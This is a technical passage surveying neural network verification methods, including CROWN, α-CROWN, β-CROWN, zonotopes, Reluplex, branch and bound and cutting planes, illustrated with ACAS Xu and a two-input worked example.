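A network with several hidden layers needs a way to carry these lines through all of them. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that starts at the output and works back to the inputs. It finds an upper bound on an output as follows:

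1. Find l and u for every hidden neuron, one layer at a time, starting from the inputs.
2. Choose an upper and a lower line for each unstable neuron.
3. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
4. Replace each neuron with one of its lines. If its weight is positive, a larger neuron value raises the output, so use the upper line. If its weight is negative, use the lower line.
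5. Each line depends on a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier. Substitute that sum and collect the terms. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until only the inputs remain.
6. Maximise the resulting formula over the box by setting each input to its upper end if its coefficient is positive and to its lower end if it is negative.

A lower bound on the output comes from reversing the choices in step 4 and minimising the formula in step 6. Step 1 uses the same procedure, treating each hidden neuron's weighted sum as the output of a shorter network. Collecting the terms before bounding them lets opposite contributions cancel, as the x₂ terms did in the example.

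For m layers of n neurons each, the work grows in proportion to m²n³. An ACAS Xu network has seven layers of at most 50 neurons, so m²n³ is at most about 6 million, which is very little work for a modern processor. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

The backward pass also helps with properties that compare actions. Pore and colleagues used interval arithmetic on their surgical controller and ruled out an action if its upper bound was below another action's lower bound. They point out that this test can fail even when both intervals are exact. Suppose one action's value runs from 0 to 1 across the region and another's is always 0.1 lower. The second action never has the highest value, but the intervals, 0 to 1 and −0.1 to 0.9, overlap almost completely.

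Pore and colleagues dealt with the overlap by dividing the region into smaller parts. Alternatively, a verifier can bound the difference between the two values. This difference is also a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so it can serve as the output in step 3. Zhang and colleagues note that this improves their bounds. To prove property 3 of ACAS Xu, it would be enough to show that the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for one of the turns is positive throughout the region, using the same turn everywhere. If different turns have the lower score in different parts of the region, no single difference is enough, and the verifier must check those parts separately.

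### Tuning the lower lines

For an unstable ReLU, any line αz with slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as the absolute value of l, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, CROWN could verify robustness to input changes up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could, but took roughly twice the computing time.

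The rule considers each neuron separately, however, and the best slope depends on how later layers use the neuron. The lower bound on y in the example shows how badly it can choose. Using the same α for both neurons gives

y ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α

Since u and |l| are both 2, the rule sets α = 1, and the bound is −2. Interval arithmetic gave 0, the true minimum. The lines also give 0 if α = 0.

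Xu and colleagues therefore adjust the slopes by gradient steps, a method now known as α-CROWN. The program starts with slopes from a quick rule such as CROWN's, then computes the bound and how much a small change in each slope would affect it. It moves every slope in the direction that tightens the bound, resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, and repeats. In the example, each step lowers α until it reaches 0. The bound is valid at every step, so the program can stop early, though the bound will be less precise.

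Most earlier complete verifiers computed their final bound with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. For each unstable neuron, the program contains the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and the upper line, which enclose a triangle when graphed. With the same l and u for every neuron in both methods, the best possible slopes give exactly the same bound as the linear program.

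Yet α-CROWN can produce a tighter bound than such a linear program, which has to keep l and u fixed because treating them as unknowns would make the problem non-linear. In α-CROWN, the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers, so adjusting those slopes can narrow the interval between l and u and make the triangle smaller. Xu and colleagues report that their computation, which runs on graphics processors, can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

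Tuning cannot prove y ≤ 2.5 in the example because the upper bound stays at 3. That bound uses only the upper lines, which are already as low as they can be, and the intervals for both sums are exact.

### Zonotopes and star sets

CROWN makes a separate backward pass for each quantity it bounds. Two other methods work forward through the network and describe all the neurons in a layer with a single geometric set, which preserves some of the dependence between those neurons.

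A zonotope is the set of points that can be reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. If two neurons depend on the same multiplier, they change together. Weighted sums cause no loss, since multiplying the centre and the vectors by the weight matrix gives the new zonotope exactly. For an unstable ReLU, the method encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new multiplier for the position between them. With new multipliers e₁ and e₂, the example becomes

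h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e₁

h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e₂

y = x₁ + 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂

This puts y between −1 and 3. The upper bound is the same as before, but y can't reach the lower bound because a sum of two ReLUs is never negative. The lower bound is negative because the parallel lower line falls below zero when z is negative. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) group Fast-Lin with the zonotope method DeepZ because both use parallel lines. They report that CROWN and the similar method DeepPoly get better results by allowing the slopes to differ.

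A zonotope needs one vector for each input that varies and another for each unstable neuron in the layers processed so far. For an ACAS Xu network, that is at most 305 vectors. Finding a neuron's bounds then takes only a sum of absolute values.

A star set also has a centre, vectors and multipliers, but any linear constraints can apply to the multipliers. It can therefore include all three sides of the triangle as constraints, which puts y between 0 and 3. The added precision makes verification slower, because finding l and u for a neuron now requires solving two linear programs, and each unstable neuron adds three constraints to every later program. An ACAS Xu network could need 600 linear programs for its hidden neurons alone. The verifier can also represent a ReLU exactly by splitting the star set in two at each unstable neuron, but the number of sets can then double each time.

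| Method | Range for y | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 to 4 | One forward pass |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | One forward pass, with an extra vector per unstable neuron |
| CROWN | −2 to 3 | A backward pass for each bound |
| α-CROWN | 0 to 3 | Many rounds of backward passes |
| Star set with triangles | 0 to 3 | Up to two linear programs per neuron |
| True range | 0 to 2 | |

### The convex relaxation barrier

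Every method in the table that uses lines or triangles stops at 3, because each one relaxes a single ReLU at a time over the interval for its weighted sum. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over that interval. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points.) So no method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex set over that interval can give tighter bounds than the triangles. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier and proved that it also holds for a family of methods that solve the dual problem, searching for the best multipliers on the constraints instead of searching over the neurons' values.

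"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" tests how much the barrier matters in practice by computing the best bound it allows. Its procedure, LP-ALL, solves linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then solves the final problem with those bounds. These are the tightest bounds that single-neuron relaxation can give, so α-CROWN cannot give tighter ones. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes.

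Salman and colleagues tested small classifiers of handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to ε. They measured the robust error, which is the share of test images for which some permitted change leads to a wrong answer. LP-ALL and a faster greedy method, which sets the slopes by a fixed rule, give upper limits on this share because they count every image they cannot prove safe as an error. An exact solver with an hour for each image gave both a lower and an upper limit. The table shows results for one network design with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways.

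| Training | ε | Exact solver | LP-ALL | Greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2 to 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On deliberately altered images | 0.1 | 16.3 to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To make the relaxation tight | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

With ordinary training, at least 13% of the images were safe but could not be proved safe with any single-neuron relaxation. With training on altered images, the figure was at least 27%. When training aimed to make the relaxation tight, the gap fell below 3 percentage points, so the gap depends heavily on how the network is trained. These networks have fewer neurons than an ACAS Xu network, though many more inputs.

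In another experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest ε they could prove safe for ten images from each of two collections. For digit classifiers with either of the first two kinds of training, the smallest harmful change that an attack program found was 1.5 to 5 times the largest change they could prove safe. For classifiers of small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times. This comparison is weaker evidence about the relaxation because an attack can miss the smallest harmful change, which makes the gap look larger.

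A theorem proves that the barrier exists, but these measurements of its size come from image classifiers. For a controller with few inputs, a verifier can split the input region into small boxes, which narrows the intervals and shrinks the triangles.

### Relaxations that go past the barrier

Salman and colleagues trace the loss of precision to three sources. The intervals don't capture how neurons in the same layer depend on each other, loose bounds in early layers make later ones looser, and every unstable neuron adds its own error. Splitting unstable neurons into their positive and negative cases addresses the third source, while other methods tighten the relaxation.

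*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but over the box of all values entering the neuron instead of the interval for their weighted sum. In the example, this allows the bounds h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, which together give y ≤ 2. The paper reports that a fast bound-propagation algorithm based on this idea outperformed the strongest possible algorithm within the barrier.

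Another approach is to write constraints that involve several neurons at once. For instance, the inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 holds for every input in the box and also limits y to 2. The number of possible combinations makes this difficult, since a layer of 50 neurons has 1,225 pairs and far more groups of three or more. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that existing methods either compute such constraints for every neuron, solve expensive optimisation problems with whole-number variables, or require the problem to be split beforehand. It proposes choosing a small set of neurons by a rule of thumb and computing joint constraints only for those.

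Cutting planes serve the same purpose. Each is an inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation do not, so adding it removes those points. Ladner and colleagues reproduce a tool description in which the developers of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, list two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, alongside α-CROWN and splitting.

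In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested BICCOS on 14 image classifiers. It verified at most 1.5 percentage points more images than β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting but has no cutting planes. However, the test does not suit cutting planes, because it limited the total Euclidean size of the change to an image, which made the input region a ball rather than a box. Chiu and colleagues left out GCP-CROWN because it cannot generate proper cuts for such regions.

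Chiu and colleagues' method addresses the loss that the diamond and the square illustrate. They distinguish geometric loss, which comes from enclosing the neurons' possible sums in too large a set, from functional loss, which comes from using a linear bound that is not the best for that set. They show that α-CROWN has no functional loss on its box of intervals, so any loss at a layer comes from the box being too large.

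Semidefinite programming, a more general form of optimisation than linear programming, can represent how neurons in a layer vary together, but it takes too much computation to be practical above about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN (2025) put a simplified version into CROWN's backward pass by adding an ellipsoid to the box. This ellipsoid must line up with the coordinate axes, so it fits badly when the true set is narrow in a slanting direction. The 2026 method also keeps the exact image of the previous layer's set under the weight matrix, which in the two-input example would be the diamond. It replaces the semidefinite constraint with a stricter condition that is faster to check.

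On five classifiers whose training did not limit their sensitivity to small changes, α-CROWN verified 0 to 5% of the images. The new bounds verified 37.5 to 90.5% without splitting, though they took eight to ten times as long as α-CROWN on three of the networks. Attacks showed that no verifier could have verified more than 53 to 98.5% of the images, depending on the network, which left 8 to 29% undecided.

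Controllers may benefit less, because their input regions are usually boxes. A ball fits badly inside a box, because in n dimensions the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. Chiu and colleagues describe an extension to boxes, but their main comparisons use balls. They also observe that existing methods based on linear relaxation usually become less effective as the region grows, even with splitting and cutting planes, because more neurons become unstable and the relaxation of each becomes looser.

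## How does a verifier reach a definite answer?

In the two-input example, the true maximum of y is 2, but every method in the previous section that encloses each neuron separately over the interval for its sum gives an upper bound of 3, so none of them proves that y ≤ 2.5. To close this gap, a verifier has to stop approximating at least some of the ReLUs and consider two cases for each, one where the neuron is on and outputs its sum, and one where it is off and outputs zero.

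### Exact encodings

Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the output is a plain weighted sum of the inputs, and the on and off states are linear conditions on those inputs. Finding the largest output is then a linear program. The example has two ReLUs and so four combinations:

| h₁ | h₂ | Conditions on the inputs | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
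| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four linear programs prove that y never exceeds 2. But N ReLUs have up to 2ᴺ combinations, as *Learning to Split* (2025) points out, so a verifier can't list them all for a network with 300 neurons.

A mixed-integer program puts all the combinations into one problem and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. It gives each unstable neuron a binary variable s, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a neuron with sum z between l and u and output h, the constraints are:

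h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·s

h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

s = 0 or s = 1

If s = 0, the third constraint forces h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If s = 1, the second and fourth together give h = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. So the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. Stable neurons need no binary variable.

Solvers usually begin by letting s take any value between 0 and 1. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) shows that this gives the same triangle as in the previous section. For a given z, the two upper limits on h meet at s = (z − l)/(u − l). At that point h = u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the triangle's upper line. In the example, the input (1, 0) then allows s = 0.75 and h = 1.5 for both neurons, which again gives y = 3. The problem is hard only because each s must be 0 or 1.

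### Reluplex

General-purpose solvers handled this poorly in 2017. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks to four logic solvers and to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, with a four-hour limit. Two of the logic solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi answered three in about a second each, but ran out of time whenever it had to split the problem into cases. Reluplex answered all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. Every query had a solution, so the test did not measure how quickly the tools could prove that a query has none.

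Reluplex extends the simplex method, which keeps a tentative value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. Simplex corrects the out-of-bounds values one at a time by adjusting other variables. It stops when every value is within its bounds, or when it finds one that no adjustment can correct, which proves that there is no solution.

Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, its sum z and its output h, and temporarily allows them to violate h = max(0, z). It first repairs values that are out of bounds, then looks for a neuron that violates this equation and changes z or h to satisfy it. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and output y = h₁ + h₂. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

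1. All values start at 0. Since y is too low, Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Because y = h₁ + h₂, it raises h₁ to 0.5.
3. Now h₁ is 0.5 but its sum z₁ is still 0, so it raises z₁ to 0.5.
4. Because z₁ = x, it raises x to 0.5. Because z₂ = −x, it lowers z₂ to −0.5.
5. The second neuron's output, 0, already agrees with its negative sum. Every constraint holds, and x = 0.5 is a solution.

Reluplex did not need to fix in advance which neurons were on. In harder problems, repairing one neuron can repeatedly break another, so Reluplex splits a neuron into its on and off cases after five repairs. It also tightens the bounds on the variables as it runs. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the tighter bounds determined whether each remaining neuron was on or off.

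Reluplex was run on each of the ten ACAS Xu properties for every network to which the property applies, 171 combinations in total. It proved the property in 130 cases, found counterexamples in 36, and timed out in five. The hours and splits in the table are totals for the runs that finished.

| Property | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
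| 2 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| 3 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | | |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Property 3 took about 11 minutes per network and property 1 nearly three hours. The networks are the same size, but property 1 covers a far larger input region. The longest chain of nested splits averaged at most 69 splits for any property, far fewer than the 300 neurons in each network.

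Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It monitored the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee that its proofs are sound.

### Branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and several other verifiers are versions of branch and bound, an optimisation method that dates from 1960. It works as a loop:

1. Search for a counterexample by running the network on sample inputs, or by moving an input step by step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If one turns up, stop: the property is false.
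2. Bound the output over each open part of the problem, and discard every part for which the bound proves the property.
3. If no part is left, stop: the property is true.
4. Otherwise choose an open part, split it into two smaller parts that cover it completely, and return to step 1.

A loose bound leads to more splits but never makes the answer wrong. There are two ways to split. An input split cuts the range of one input in two, while a neuron split fixes one unstable ReLU as on in one part and off in the other.

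Splitting also helps when a property compares actions. For property 3, the verifier can show that one turn scores better than "clear of conflict" in one part of the input region and that a different turn does so in another.

The order in which the verifier visits the parts matters mainly when the property is false, because if the property is true, the verifier has to deal with every part eventually. Bunel and colleagues take the part with the worst bound first, which tends to lead to a counterexample sooner. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) also focuses on this choice and replaces the rule of visiting parts level by level.

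### The example, finished both ways

With neuron splits, the verifier starts with h₁. In the part where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, h₁ is 0, so y = h₂, which is at most 2. In the part where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂. The upper line for h₂ is still (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, so

y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1

which reaches 3 at (1, 1). This part needs a second split, on x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂, and if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁. Both are at most 2. Two splits have proved the property, and the bound is now exact.

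With input splits, the verifier might first cut x₁ at 0. In the half where x₁ ≤ 0, both sums lie between −2 and 1, so each upper line is (z + 2)/3 and

y ≤ (2x₁ + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3

In the half where x₁ ≥ 0, both sums lie between −1 and 2, and

y ≤ 4(x₁ + 1)/3 ≤ 8/3

This is about 2.67, still too high. Splitting the input region at x₂ = 0 then makes one neuron stable in each part. Where x₂ ≥ 0, h₁ is always on, and y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which is at most 2.5. The other part has the same bound by symmetry, so the property holds, but with no margin.

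Splitting x₁ again, at 0.5, would have given better bounds, 1.8 and 2.4. A rule that always cuts the longest side of the box would split x₂ instead, because x₂ has the wider range by then. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a rule that splits the input to which the bound is most sensitive. Such a rule would choose x₁, because x₂ does not appear in the bound 4(x₁ + 1)/3.

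The two methods differ more when the limit is closer to the true maximum. Proving y ≤ 2.1 by repeatedly halving the range of x₁ takes five splits, and no number of input splits can prove y ≤ 2 with these linear bounds. Every box around the corner (1, 1), however small, contains inputs on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, so h₂ remains unstable there and its upper line adds a little to the bound. Neuron splitting always finishes, at least in exact arithmetic, because a network has finitely many neurons.

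### When each kind of split pays

An input split narrows the intervals in every layer. It also never produces an empty part, as a neuron split can when it combines neuron states that no input produces. Input splits suit a network with few inputs and a wide region, where halving one range noticeably changes most of the sums. In an image with hundreds of pixels, halving the range of one pixel changes almost nothing. If each pixel can vary only slightly, many neurons are already stable, and fixing the state of one that is still unstable removes its error completely.

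*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that input splits work with any activation function, while neuron splits give a complete method only for piecewise linear ones such as ReLU. A smooth activation function cannot be divided into a finite number of linear pieces.

Bunel and colleagues compared the methods on 188 ACAS Xu properties. Their best input-splitting method, BaBSB, settled 98.4% of them within an hour, while Reluplex settled 79.3% within two hours. BaBSB estimates how much splitting each input would help and splits the one with the largest estimated improvement. The comparison somewhat favours BaBSB because it used Gurobi for its linear programs, while Reluplex used a solver that may be slower.

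The result also gives only limited support for splitting inputs, because most of BaBSB's lead came from tighter bounds and from choosing the right input to split, which reduced the number of parts about tenfold. A simpler method that always split the longest side of the region did only slightly better than one that split neurons and recomputed all the bounds each time. BaBSB took 1.81 seconds per part on average, compared with 0.30 seconds for Reluplex, but it needed far fewer parts.

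On handwritten-digit classifiers with 784 inputs, BaBSB did much worse than a mixed-integer solver. Reluplex and three other tools that split neurons failed on every property in a preliminary test, even though the properties were all easy and the tools had 100 seconds for each. Bunel and colleagues' BaBSR also splits neurons, but it did better than the mixed-integer solver. It scores every unstable neuron in a single backward pass and splits the one with the highest score. It kept its lead on a larger network with 4,804 neurons, but on a smaller version the mixed-integer solver did slightly better on the hardest properties.

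Input splitting can do worse than other methods even when a network has few inputs. On small artificial networks with 5 to 25 inputs and strong correlations between neurons in the same layer, Bunel and colleagues' two input-splitting methods did worst and the mixed-integer solver did best.

Current tools therefore keep both kinds of splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time. α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks, with tight bounds from α-CROWN.

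### β-CROWN: making the split count

A fast backward pass minimises or maximises a formula over the whole input box and ignores the condition that defines each part of a neuron split. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that a plain neuron split may therefore fail to tighten the bound.

The example shows this when the verifier looks for a lower bound on y. In the part where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first neuron gives h₁ = x₁ + x₂. With 0 as the lower line for h₂,

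y ≥ x₁ + x₂

The minimum of this formula over the box is −2, at (−1, −1), which is outside the part. α-CROWN had found a lower bound of 0 before the split, so the split made the bound worse.

A linear program can include the missing condition, but solving one for every part is slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put it into the backward pass instead. They choose a multiplier β ≥ 0 and subtract β(x₁ + x₂) from the right-hand side. Within the part, this amount is never negative, so subtracting it leaves a valid lower bound:

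y ≥ (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂)

Over the whole box, the minimum is now −2|1 − β|. It rises from −2 at β = 0 to 0 at β = 1. The program improves β and the slopes α together by gradient steps. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time.

The multipliers also expose empty parts. Take the one-input network with the spike, whose neurons switch at 0.34, 0.35 and 0.36. Neuron splits can produce a part in which the first neuron is off, so x ≤ 0.34, and the third is on, so x ≥ 0.36. No input satisfies both. If both conditions have the same multiplier β, the subtracted terms are

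β(0.34 − x) + β(x − 0.36) = −0.02β

Subtracting −0.02β raises the lower bound by 0.02β. As β grows, the bound rises without limit, so the verifier can discard the part. Without the multipliers, the verifier could keep splitting a part that contains no inputs.

Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound was up to a thousand times faster with β-CROWN than with linear programs on a common set of tests with classifiers of small colour photographs. Bunel and colleagues needed more than two seconds for each linear program on their 4,804-neuron network, so they could solve at most 1,800 in an hour. Some of β-CROWN's gain comes from hardware, because it needs mainly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how β-CROWN bounds thousands of parts in a single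 batch.

Entrants to the 2026 competition could choose between machines of equal cost. According to Ladner and colleagues' list, the eight highest-placed tools all ran on a machine with a graphics processor. One of these tools, NNV, used the graphics processor only for a method with probabilistic guarantees and did the rest of its work on ordinary processors.

### Cutting planes and learned conflicts

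A tighter relaxation can make splits unnecessary. In the example, the single inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 from the previous section is enough.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, noticed that a general mixed-integer solver could quickly settle some problems on which the best specialised verifiers timed out, and that it sometimes did so without splitting. They attribute this to the solver's cutting planes, which are inequalities that can combine sums, outputs and binary variables from any layers. Their method, GCP-CROWN, runs the solver on CPUs with splitting switched off to generate these inequalities. Meanwhile, a GPU runs branch and bound and includes the inequalities in the backward pass, with a multiplier for each.

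GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in oval20, a set of tests on image classifiers, in under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21 set, it verified twice as many problems as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), needs no outside solver to find its inequalities, because it derives them from parts that the verifier has already proved safe. Suppose the property holds wherever neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. Any counterexample must then satisfy

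s₁ − s₂ ≤ 0

since the left side is 1 only for that combination. Unlike an ordinary cutting plane, this inequality can exclude real behaviour of the network, but only behaviour that the verifier has shown to be harmless. The paper reports that BICCOS solves benchmarks too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

NeuralSAT uses similar information as logic instead of geometry. It adapts conflict-driven clause learning, the central technique of modern programs for solving logical formulas. When the verifier finds that a part contains no counterexample, it identifies which earlier splits were responsible and records that their combination is impossible. In the spike network, it could record that neuron 1 is on or neuron 3 is off. If it later switches neuron 3 on elsewhere in the search, it can switch neuron 1 on without computing a bound. Reluplex already used a limited form of this. If the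 fifth of eight nested splits caused a contradiction, it could undo the last three at once.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a series of related queries, such as those in a binary search for the point where a property stops holding. If a combination of neuron states yields no counterexample in one region, it can't yield one in a smaller region inside it, so the verifier can reuse that conflict when the region shrinks.

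### Smaller regions and better choices

Some recent improvements use the bound to discard part of the region. In the example, the first linear bound was y ≤ x₁ + 2. This exceeds 2.5 only where x₁ > 0.5, so any counterexample must lie there. If the verifier shrinks the box to 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and recomputes the bound, it gets y ≤ 2.4, which proves the property without a split.

The α,β-CROWN team added a method of this kind, Clip-and-Verify, in 2025. It works with both input and neuron splits, according to the team's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It reduced the problem size and the total running time by more than 50% when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which serve as evidence that a controlled system settles into a stable state. CORA also repeatedly narrows the region to the inputs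 that could still be unsafe.

Researchers are also still improving how verifiers choose which neuron to split, because a good split makes much more progress than a poor one (*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, 2026). A common rule, filtered smart branching, computes actual bounds for the few neurons with the best estimated scores and splits the one that helps most. *Learning to Split* instead uses reinforcement learning to train the rule that chooses the neuron. A poor learned choice can slow the verifier down but can't make a proof wrong, because the two parts still cover the whole problem.

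## Why does the cost grow with the number of inputs?

A branch-and-bound verifier spends most of its time bounding the output over each part of the problem, so its running time depends mainly on how many parts it needs. That number depends on how many inputs vary within the region, how wide their ranges are, how many neurons are unstable, and how close the output comes to a forbidden one. Hard problems often combine several of these factors, so people can easily blame the number of inputs for a delay that has another cause.

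All five inputs vary in the regions for ACAS Xu properties 1 and 3, but the regions differ in width, and the one for property 1 has about 8,000 times the volume. In the runs that finished, Reluplex made about 30 times as many splits per network for property 1 as for property 3. The difference in volume probably explains much of this, although the two properties also put different conditions on the output.

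### Counting the cells of a grid

The simplest way to verify a property by splitting is to cut the region into a grid of equal cells and run the network once at the centre of each. This works if the engineer knows how fast the output can change. Suppose the property is f(x) ≥ 0, and changing every input by at most r changes f by at most L·r, where L is a Lipschitz constant. Suppose also that f is at least m, the safety margin, everywhere in the region.

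In a cell with sides of length s, no point differs from the centre by more than s/2 in any input. If f is at least m at the centre, it is therefore at least m − Ls/2 throughout the cell, which proves the property there as long as s ≤ 2m/L. If each of the d inputs has a range of width w, the grid needs

(wL / 2m)ᵈ cells,

with the number in brackets rounded up.

For the two-input network from the previous sections, w = 2 and L = 2. The true maximum of y is 2, so the property y ≤ 2.5 has a margin of 0.5, and the grid needs four pieces per input, or 16 cells. The property y ≤ 2.1 has a margin of 0.1 and needs 400 cells. For y ≤ 2, the margin is zero, so no grid is fine enough.

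Width, slope and margin determine how many pieces each input needs, and the number of cells is that number raised to the power of the number of inputs. With ten pieces per input, five inputs need 10⁵ cells, which take 0.1 seconds to check at a million cells a second. Sixteen inputs need 10¹⁶ cells, which take about 317 years at the same rate. Doubling the width or halving the margin multiplies the number of cells by 32 for five inputs and by 65,536 for sixteen. The slope L also tends to grow with the number of inputs, because it has to allow for all of them changing at once.

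An input adds to the number of pieces only if its range is wider than 2m/L. Otherwise, as with an input that does not vary, a single piece covers the whole range. The number of pieces therefore grows with the number of inputs that need cutting, which can be far fewer than the network has.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues give the corresponding limit in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. A program that keeps halving a box with sides of length 1 until the pieces have sides of length ε can need up to 2^(d·log₂(1/ε)) splits, or (1/ε)ᵈ. For ε = 0.1, this is again 10ᵈ.

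Even a network with few inputs can take a long time to analyze. Mapping exactly which input values were safe took 196 minutes for one network and 234 minutes for another, though each had only two inputs. An exact map has to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe values, where the margin is zero, so the program keeps cutting the cells along that boundary into smaller ones.

### Splitting only where the bound fails

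A uniform grid uses cells of the same size everywhere, even where the output is far from violating the property. Branch and bound splits a part only if its bound fails to prove the property. In the two-input network, it proved y ≤ 2.1 by halving only the range of x₁, five times, which produced six parts instead of 400 cells. Elsaleh and colleagues halve the widest range whenever a query times out, but 189 of their queries about Lyapunov functions finished without any input splits.

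The choice of which input to split matters more as the number of inputs grows. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes a strategy that halves every input's range at once. With d inputs, each step turns one cell into 2ᵈ cells, or 32 for five inputs and 65,536 for sixteen. The paper suggests using the network's slopes to select a few inputs to split instead, and describes its own method as most effective for controllers with relatively few inputs.

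*Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) proposes a rule based on the neurons whose relaxation is not exact, rather than on how strongly each input affects the output. These neurons are the source of the looseness.

Adaptive splitting loses its advantage when the output depends on many inputs together and comes close to violating the property in many separate parts of the input region. The verifier then has to split the range of every input and can't discard large parts of the region early. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that inputs often interact so strongly that the verifier must split several of them before the bound becomes more precise, so the number of divisions grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

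*Out of the Shadows* (2025) gives some evidence that plain splitting can be enough when there are few inputs. Its method adds a step called input refinement, which reduced the number of parts on every benchmark and saved time on all but three. Those three have few inputs, and simple input splitting was already fast on two of them, including ACAS Xu.

### Counting the pieces of the network's function

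The grid argument depends on the margin, but counting the linear pieces of a ReLU network's function gives a limit on the work that does not. A verifier could in principle get an exact answer by solving one linear program for each piece, so it needs at most as many linear programs as there are pieces.

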